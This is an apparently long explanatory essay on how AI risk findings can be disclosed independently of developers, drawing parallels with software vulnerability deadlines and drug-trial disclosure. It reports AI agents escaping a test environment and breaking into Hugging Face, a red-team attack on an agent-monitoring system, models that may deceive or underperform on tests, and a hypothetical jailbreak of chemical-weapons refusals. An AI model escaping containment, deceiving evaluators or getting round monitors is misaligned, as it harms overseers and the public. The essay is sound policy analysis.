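# Publishing AI risk findings: how disclosure can stay independent of the institutions that produce them

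## AI risk findings and who controls their release

An AI risk finding is evidence that an AI system, or a developer's handling of it, could cause serious harm. Anyone can make one, including an engineer reading logs, a university researcher, a government tester or a customer who notices something odd. Publishing a finding gets that evidence to people who can act on it. But most of the evidence is held by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build and sell the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. This gives them reasons both to look for dangers and to keep quiet about what they find.

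Some findings concern a dangerous capability, such as a test showing that a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Others concern a failed safeguard, meaning a protection the developer relies on that doesn't work. In March 2026, one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves. The staff member found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A third kind of finding is an unreported incident, where the harm or near miss has already happened and only insiders know. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause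 investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to independent researchers.

### Why developers hold most of the evidence

Testing a frontier model properly requires access to the model, records of how people use it, and a lot of computing power. In the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) says that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Researchers who stay in academia often depend on corporate partnerships for computing time.

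Outside researchers can learn only so much by testing the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons to expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may run their most dangerous systems only in-house, or offer them only to selected customers. They may publish less about a system to keep the details from criminals and hostile states. As systems grow more complicated, with several models working on one problem, the final output reveals less about how they reached it. More capable models may also give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on tests.

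Company publications have not made up the difference. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on public disclosure. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about measures against those risks. Those scores predate the reporting laws of 2025 and 2026. Scientific journals also carry little of this evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, found only 28 (1.3 percent) on dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, deception by models and the control of untrustworthy models. Editors and referees therefore seldom handle the findings that matter most here, which are more likely to go through company lawyers and communications staff.

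### Publication priority

A disclosure channel is a route by which a finding reaches those who can act on it: the developer, other developers, a government or the public. Capture occurs when an institution controls a channel and has an interest in what the channel reveals. Publication priority is the opposite arrangement, in which risk findings are released according to their importance to safety, regardless of who found them or whom they embarrass. The term is a description rather than the name of an established doctrine, and it is unrelated to scientific "priority", which means credit for being first.

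Parts of the rule appear in current proposals. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, who work for evaluation organizations themselves, say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that outside evaluators should issue their findings "whether favorable or unfavorable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

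The rule covers the reasons for a release decision and allows findings to go to different audiences. A finding can go to the developer first, or in full only to a government agency, without breaking the rule. Withholding a finding because it would hurt a product launch breaks it.

### Seven points of control

An institution that wants to suppress or soften a finding can influence which questions are studied, who gets access, whether and when results are published, what is redacted, how results are framed, and what penalties follow publication. Much of the documented evidence comes from social media companies, whose internal research has leaked more than once. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) collects these cases. They show how the methods work, but not how often AI developers use them.

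Control over which questions get studied is the hardest kind to detect, because research that was never done leaves nothing to leak. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm; Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Study design can also bias the answer. Meta's researchers accepted a looser statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being than outside collaborators and Meta staff applied to its possible harms. In a study of the 2020 US election, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less. This result was statistically significant before correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.015)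 but not after (p = 0.076). Such corrections are good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that 0.076 would have counted as an effect in the benefits study.

AI developers can limit outside checks by controlling access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve individual members of their teams and to choose which employees they could speak to. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Developers can also refuse a review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

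Permission to publish usually depends on a contract. Scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval before publishing their work. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing an AI company's confidential information without the company's consent. Governments can also restrict publication. In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests models, to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources for this.

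Timing matters more in AI than in slower fields. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A warning delayed by a few months may describe an outdated product. An embargo, an agreed and time-limited delay before publication, gives the developer time to fix the problem, but a delay with no end date has the same effect as a refusal to allow publication. Developers can also rush the evaluation itself. Kalkar and colleagues describe demands for turnaround times so short that evaluators cannot reach confident conclusions.

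Legitimate secrecy and self-protection are hardest to tell apart in redaction, the removal of passages before release. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. One partial remedy is a redaction statement, an evaluator's public note on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR attached one to its account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR wrote that, except where the text explicitly noted it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). Readers still have to take the evaluator's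 word for it, but the evaluator has made a public claim that a leak or a lawsuit could later show to be false.

Framing changes how readers interpret the facts without changing the facts themselves. OpenAI commented on that same investigation beyond its redactions, and METR (2026) made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of those edits may have removed errors, but an outsider cannot tell without the earlier draft. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also published its own 37-page account the same day METR and its partner, the nonprofit Redwood Research, released their 91 pages. METR had not seen OpenAI's version beforehand and had not set out to verify it. Over a longer period, a company can frame a whole subject by publishing its good news and withholding the rest. Meta's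 researchers have reported that Facebook helps people grieve and mobilizes voters, and both claims may well be true.

Penalties for publishing risk findings, including dismissal, lawsuits and lost access, affect the next researcher as much as the one penalized. Google and the researcher Timnit Gebru parted ways after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe as a firing. Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over a study reporting that hate speech on the platform had increased after he bought it. AI developers can deter researchers with less effort through their terms of service, which often prohibit safety research. Bommasani and colleagues describe the result as an implied threat to ban, or even sue, people who demonstrate flaws.

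### Suppression and self-censorship

Deliberate suppression requires a decision, such as an executive's choice to withhold a study or a lawyer's refusal of consent, and that decision may leave a memo behind. The oil industry left many such memos. From the late 1960s, its own researchers linked carbon dioxide to global warming, while ExxonMobil publicly called climate projections uncertain or speculative. Leaks and litigation can expose such conduct, but only some of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the known leaks from technology companies point to a much larger volume of hidden research. That is plausible, but people leak only what they think is worth the risk, so nobody can extrapolate from leaks with much confidence.

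Evaluators can censor themselves without being ordered to. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and valued the access OpenAI ultimately gave them. In an unusually frank admission, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it could not do them without the access and tokens (units of model use) that companies supply.

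The pressure inside companies can be social. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and collectively explain away warnings. Risks can also go unreported because of how a company selects researchers. If it funds or admits only those whose methods tend to find little harm, their combined findings will favor the company even if each researcher reports honestly.

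Suppression and self-censorship need different remedies. A law against retaliation, or a contract that gives the company no veto, addresses suppression. These measures do much less for an evaluator who holds back for fear of not being invited again next year, and even the company that benefits may not notice this caution. The evaluator's position would change only if the company could not withdraw access or funding.

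### Reasons to withhold

Publishing AI risk findings can create a considerable information hazard, which is the risk of harm from spreading true information. A method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so publishing it can help attackers exploit products whose makers have had no warning. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and few advocates of openness object to that.

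Commercial secrecy also has a reasonable basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators may leak security details, carry know-how from one client to a competitor or, in extreme cases, misuse the model themselves. Technical, legal and physical precautions can lower these risks but take some staff time. Privacy is a concern when the evidence consists of users' conversations or personal data in a training set.

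People who want more disclosure mostly accept that some information should stay confidential. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except their employers. In the same letter, which Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes at length, they conceded that people reporting risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

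The disagreement is over how often the reasons apply and who decides whether they do. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the trade-off is milder than companies suggest, because current practice is so immature that developers could disclose more with little or no harm to security or their competitive position. A developer loses little by publishing what its rivals already know. General facts about a risk seldom help an attacker. For specific vulnerabilities, Bommasani and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or a set period. Their argument is persuasive for most of what a risk report contains, but weaker for findings about weapons, where a fix may not exist and an attacker can learn where to look from even a general description. Somebody has to judge whether to release those findings, and under most present arrangements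 that is the developer, which also stands to gain from withholding them.

### One finding, three finders

Suppose a company sells access to a chat model that it has trained to refuse questions about making chemical weapons, but a certain wording gets the model to answer in usable detail. An employee, an outside researcher and an invited evaluator each discover this independently in the same week. They all have the same finding, which has three separable parts: the fact that the safeguard fails, the wording that defeats it, and what the company does once it knows. The public has a strong claim to know the first and third. Hardly anyone needs the wording except the people who must repair this model or similar ones.

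The employee can search the usage logs to see whether a customer has already found the trick. She may also learn that a colleague reported it months ago and that managers shipped the model anyway. She has signed an NDA. May she still go to the board, a regulator or a journalist? Does the law protect her if selling a model with a known vulnerability is legal?

The outside researcher has an ordinary paid account and has agreed only to the terms of service, which may forbid what he did. He cannot see the logs, but he could post the wording online immediately. Does he have to tell the company first? If it does not answer, how long should he wait? Who warns the other developers whose models may fail in the same way?

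The invited evaluator found the flaw in an unreleased version of the company's model. Her contract lets the company read her draft and remove confidential information, and she hopes to test the next model too. May she publish the failure if the company calls it confidential, or if the model goes on sale before her report is ready? What may she say if the contract covered only the model's hacking ability and she found the weapons answer by accident?

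## Software vulnerabilities, 1988 to 2026: publication deadlines the vendor cannot veto

How long to wait for a company that does not answer is an old problem for outside researchers in software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner has not allowed, such as handing over files. The vendor is whoever maintains the program, whether a large company or a few volunteers, and a patch is the vendor's fix. Since about 2000, many researchers have told the vendor first, set a publication date, and published on that date even if the vendor had done nothing.

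### From private notice to public mailing lists

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student had released, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators had no central place to report what they saw or to ask for a fix. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, describe a body that takes reports, brokers fixes among all the affected vendors and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. (Since July 2026 a tool called FLARE-AI has routed reports of AI flaws there too.)

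In its first twelve years, CERT/CC normally withheld the details of a flaw until the vendor had a patch, and it set no deadline for the patch, so a vendor could keep a flaw secret by doing nothing. Delay also saved the vendor money, because the vendor pays the engineers who write a patch while its customers bear most of the damage from an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are therefore too generous to those years when they add that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

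Impatient researchers turned to mailing lists. Scott Chasin started Bugtraq in 1993 for open discussion of flaws, including how to exploit them. In July 2002, the month the security company Symantec agreed to buy Bugtraq's owner, Len Rose started a rival list for people who distrusted moderators. He called it Full-Disclosure, after the view that whoever finds a flaw should publish everything about it to everyone at once, without giving the vendor advance notice.

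Google (2010) summarized the debate over when to publish software flaws. Supporters of responsible disclosure, the older name for coordinated disclosure, argued that telling the vendor first spares users from attacks they cannot yet defend against. Supporters of full disclosure replied that attackers may already be using the flaw, so users need to know immediately, and that publicity forces vendors to fix it faster. Google's security staff saw no consensus on which policy made users safer.

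### Deadlines from 2000 onwards

In 2000, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, one of two compromises that appeared that year. It was a short set of terms that researchers could send along with a report. Its second version gave the vendor five working days to reply and set no deadline for a fix. A vendor that replied and kept the finder informed could negotiate for more time, but if it went silent, the finder was free to publish.

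CERT/CC added the limit on repairs that October, saying it would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It reserved the right to publish earlier or later, for instance earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair required changing a technical standard. It did not publish exploits, which are working attacks.

Other organizations chose longer periods. The Zero Day Initiative, a program of the security company Trend Micro, has bought vulnerabilities from researchers and passed them to vendors since 2005. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that the program generally allowed vendors 120 days, but could publish 15 business days after a first failed attempt to reach them. In 2022 it cut the period to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left behind by a faulty patch, because it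 had been paying for the same bugs more than once.

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software from any company, and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published the details. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. During that time, according to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. Vendors found the new deadline rigid. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and the next month it introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a fix within those 14 days. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install a patch before it published the details, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

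In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. It kept the technical details back. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may fix a driver while the phone makers that use it take months to pass the fix on, often because they have not heard of the problem. The announcements were meant to alert the phone makers, but they also make the existence of a finding public before the vendor has had much chance to bargain over it, and they show roughly when the vendor was told.

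### One bug under three regimes

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed photo can take over a certain phone. She sends the vendor a technical description, usually with a small program that demonstrates the flaw, and the countdown to publication begins. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real. During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a patch, then ships it. Users install the patch, and the researcher publishes her description.

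The table shows the day her description becomes public, depending on when the vendor ships a patch. The last row applies Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which was in force from 2021 to November 2026.

| Regime | Patch on day 60 | Patch on day 97 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's discretion | Day 60 or later, if ever | Day 97 or later, if ever | Never |
| CERT/CC's 45 days | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
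| Project Zero's 90 days plus grace | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 |

If disclosure is left to the vendor, the phone's owner may see only an update labeled "security improvements." Under the 45-day rule, she learns of the danger 15 days before she can get the patch if the vendor releases it on day 60, or 52 days before if the vendor releases it on day 97. She could switch off photo previews in the meantime, but attackers have the same description. Under Project Zero's rule, the patch comes out before the description in both of these cases, provided that the vendor that takes 97 days has asked for the grace period.

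The regimes differ most when the vendor does nothing. The finding then stays secret under the first regime but is published under the other two. Project Zero makes the restricted entry in its bug tracker public on day 90 and labels it "Deadline-Exceeded". If the vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero does not wait the 90 days. It treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss, and publishes it with an assessment of the vendor's response.

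Google can still make exceptions to the deadline. Project Zero lists 10 among 2,103 cases, and the longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Google also competes with many of the vendors Project Zero reports on, but it is reassuring that Project Zero applies the deadline to Google too. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reports whose deadlines had passed without a fix, and five of them concerned Google's Pixel phones or Android.

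### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Vendors can usually meet a publication deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities before users could get a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5 percent in time. These figures don't show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over ones without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other bugs.

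In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how vendors behaved when a flaw was already public and when it was still secret. They used a hazard model to estimate the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not yet done so, adjusting for factors such as the severity of the flaw and the type of vendor. Publication raised that chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level.

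In an invented example that shows the size of this effect, a vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any day takes about 69 days to reach an even chance of having released one, while a vendor with a 2.5 percent chance takes about 27. The study also found that open-source vendors, whose code anyone can read, patched faster than others, and that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. So it seems to matter who publishes a flaw, as well as whether it is published.

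Flaws did not become public at random, however, and those that became public early may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The data also predate the automatic updates that most phones and browsers now receive. The estimate concerns flaws that were actually public, whereas a deadline works mainly by threatening publication. The best support for the effect of that threat is theoretical. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to patch and a public body that chooses when to publish. In this model, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and the public body can improve the outcome by shortening the period of secrecy.

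### How much publication helps attackers

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on unpublished vulnerabilities and identified 18 that had been exploited. Attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before publication, so secrecy had not protected the victims. But after publication the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, so both sides of the disclosure debate can cite the study. A few skilled attackers pick their targets before publication and many others join in afterwards, so the harm from publication depends heavily on whether users have a patch by then.

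Project Zero maintains that publishing the occasional unfixed bug makes little short-term difference to attackers. An attacker usually needs to chain several flaws to take over a device, and the team typically publishes only one. It argues that anyone able to find the others and build a reliable attack could have managed without its help. The argument was plausible when few people had the skills to build such an attack, but the team offered it as a judgment from experience, not a measurement.

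The argument over embargoes depends largely on how often two people find the same bug. If only the finder and the vendor know of it, a long embargo does users no harm. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the rate of rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart, of the research organization RAND, examined a private stockpile of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied bugs that researchers had reported in browsers and other software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were rediscovered within a year. At a constant rate, someone else would have about a 1.4 to 5.4 percent chance of finding a given bug during a 90-day embargo, which vendors could reasonably call a tolerable risk.

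### Legal threats and bounty contracts

A deadline only works if the finder is free to publish. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, was due to tell the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, which carry much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already patched the flaw he used in his demonstration, but Cisco and his employer withdrew the talk, and Cisco sent people to tear the pages on it out of the printed conference book. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies went to court, and he settled by accepting an injunction that barred him from discussing the material again. The injunction came too late to stop the talk, but few researchers would give up a job and face a lawsuit to publish.

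Companies can also pay finders to agree to stay silent. Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, became common in the 2010s. Many are private, meaning that the company invites selected researchers, who sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing mainly about AI developers' versions of these contracts, cite legal scholars who found that such NDAs had begun to erode the older norm of an embargo lasting a few months. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to report an organization's flaws to it.

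Uber used such a contract in 2016 to conceal a data breach. Two hackers had copied data on 57 million of its customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty program and had them sign NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. The company disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. Most bounty NDAs don't cover up anything like this, but a company that uses one to keep a vulnerability secret permanently can also hide how it responded.

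Bounties do not require this secrecy. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that Google will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after it fixes the bug. Researchers can propose edits and stay anonymous. Google still has some control, because the 30 days start only when it has fixed the bug. A report on a flaw it never fixes would stay private unless the researcher published it.

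Companies that supply bug-finding tools can also restrict publication. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives partner organizations a model called Mythos to search for vulnerabilities. According to Quartz (2026), partners initially had to keep their findings inside the program. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed the usual disclosure standards.

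### Governments that receive reports first

Governments also want vulnerabilities, both to protect their own networks and to break into other people's. In the United States, a board of officials from several agencies decides case by case whether to tell the vendor about a flaw the government has found or bought, or to keep it for espionage and policing. The board follows the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The National Security Agency (NSA), which uses such flaws, also runs the board's secretariat.

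In 2015 the NSA said that it had released more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. The figure does not show how long the agency held them before release or how dangerous the ones it withheld were. In April 2017 an unknown group leaked EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers in many countries, including those in British hospitals. Under the charter for the government's vulnerability review process, agreements with private or foreign partners, including NDAs, can also limit what the government discloses.

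Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers may not publish before the vendor has a patch unless the vendor and the authorities agree, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the vendor. These rules stop researchers from setting their own deadlines and give the state early knowledge of unpatched flaws. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a component used by a vast number of programs, and reported it to the US-based foundation that maintains the component. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

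The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires less. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of connected products and software have had to report a vulnerability once they know attackers are exploiting it. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The report goes to a national incident response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other affected countries. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives a copy at the same time, but only part of it if the manufacturer invokes exceptional circumstances.

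While the Cyber Resilience Act was still in draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government store of unpatched flaws would attract spies, including the governments' own. The duty to report is narrow, which partly answers this objection. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly discovered flaw triggers the duty only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation. Manufacturers must also notify affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, so a vendor can no longer lawfully keep an ongoing attack secret. The reporting duty does not cover the far more common bug that a researcher finds before any known attacker does. For those bugs, the finder's own deadline remains the main source of pressure on the vendor.

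### AI-found bugs and shorter deadlines

In 2026, AI models undermined the assumption that a bug stays private for months. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two cases from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst. In the first, he reported a flaw that let customers of an online store buy goods for free, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In the second, he compared the code of the web framework React before and after a patch, and a language model helped him turn the difference into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. These are one man's examples, and he chose them to make a point, but eleven reports in six weeks are hard to reconcile with the rediscovery rates of 2017.

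The same article describes an embargo that failed. Researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

Project Zero responded on November 13, 2026 with *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which announced that the team would publish vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor had patched them. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The policy drops the extra 30 days for installing patches, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The photo bug in the table would become public on day 90 in all three columns. Under the 2028 rule, it would become public on day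 30, well before either patch. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy, and the team still allows rare exceptions.

The new rule also leaves the vendor less to argue about. Project Zero had often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a bug counted as fixed or whether the grace period applied. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that this negotiation was becoming unmanageable. The team will still check for fixes, but whether a bug is fixed no longer affects the publication date.

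Vendors could not veto the shorter deadline, but Project Zero agreed to phase it in gradually because of their concerns. When consulted, they warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also said that a strict deadline could lead vendors to fix a minor bug before a worse one that had no deadline, and that those who saw no chance of fixing a bug in time might stop trying.

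Some companies will have to fix bugs much faster to meet the 30-day limit. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that Project Zero lists as resolved by November 3, vendors resolved 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. These figures slightly overstate vendors' speed because they leave out reports that were still open. Samsung typically took more than two months, while the volunteer developers of FreeType, a program that draws fonts, never needed more than four days. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. Her reply addresses his concern only for bugs reported by Project Zero, which are carefully checked and relatively few.

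Anthropic reports far more vulnerabilities than Project Zero. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 that its Claude models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. Project Zero's vendors achieved 95.5 percent. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers because many of the reports are recent and some will be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside firm's check. Even so, publishing thousands of unfixed flaws on schedule would be very different from publishing Project Zero's handful.

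Anthropic nevertheless chose shorter deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic will generally accept a maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw lower can gain 15 days. When serious bugs passed the existing 90-day deadline in November, Anthropic gave the maintainers another 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and generally not those that outsiders report to Anthropic.

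Not all AI developers agree that more bugs call for shorter deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default because OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. OpenAI keeps the right to publish when it sees a public interest in doing so. The argument for more time has some merit when a repair is complicated. But open-ended timelines give a slow vendor no deadline, which is the arrangement Project Zero's researchers abandoned. The policy was also written a year before Anand's eleven reports.

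With so many findings waiting for review, outsiders also need a way to tell whether the finder is withholding any, so Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Recovering the text from its hash is impractical, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different hash. Anthropic lists a finding's hash before telling the maintainer, and reveals the project and the type of bug when the embargo ends. Anyone can then check that the published details match the original entry. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. The ledger held 7,349 entries in early November 2026. Outsiders cannot use it to detect a finding that Anthropic never entered, and the dates on the entries come from the company's own records, but if an entry stays unexplained for a year, outsiders can ask about that specific entry.

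## Drug trials, 1998 to 2026: registering studies before their results are known

Anthropic's ledger of hashes applies an older idea from medicine, recording a study before outsiders know its results. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by assigning them at random to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo (a dummy pill). The sponsor, often the drug's manufacturer, pays for the trial and tends to control the data. A sponsor that disliked a result could enforce a contract that kept the investigators quiet, leave the trial unpublished, or publish a different, more favorable measurement from the same trial.

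### Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug meant to remove the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. She needed company funding for a larger trial, and in April 1993 she signed a contract that let the Canadian manufacturer Apotex control communication of the data until a year after the trial ended. An inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) later found that this clause complied fully with University of Toronto policy. Apotex also supported her earlier pilot study, under a 1995 contract with no such clause.

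In early 1996 Olivieri saw in the pilot study's data that the drug was losing its effect, which would leave patients' organs exposed to iron. Apotex disputed the risk. The chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed her to inform patients, and when she prepared to do so, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told them or anyone else. The company said it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. She told her patients and the regulators despite further warnings, and in August 1998 she published her findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

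She had little help from the institutions around her. A doctors' mutual defense organization paid for her lawyers during the first two years, while the university was negotiating with Apotex over what would have been the largest donation in its history. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her program. It restored her authority within three weeks, after scientists from abroad and the university intervened. Her collaborator Gideon Koren, whose research Apotex still funded, had meanwhile reanalyzed the trial data and published articles calling the drug effective and safe. He did not disclose the funding or the risks she had found.

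Accounts of the case differ. Arnold Naimark, whom the hospital hired to review it, faulted Olivieri for signing the contract and the hospital for its weak policies, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Drug Trials Controversy*. Olivieri considered him biased and did not take part. CAUT's inquiry concluded in 2001 that Naimark had accepted incorrect testimony against her. CAUT campaigns for academic freedom and was hardly neutral, but its *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* also covers later decisions by three independent bodies and her exoneration. European regulators licensed the drug in 1999 and American regulators in 2011. CAUT's inquiry held that an investigator with a reasonable basis for suspecting a risk must tell participants even if other scientists disagree, because otherwise the participants have not given informed consent to continue.

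Her disclosure depended on her having the data and being willing to risk a lawsuit. In a trial spread over many hospitals, often only the sponsor has the full results, and it can keep a failure quiet without threatening anyone.

### What 74 antidepressant trials looked like in print

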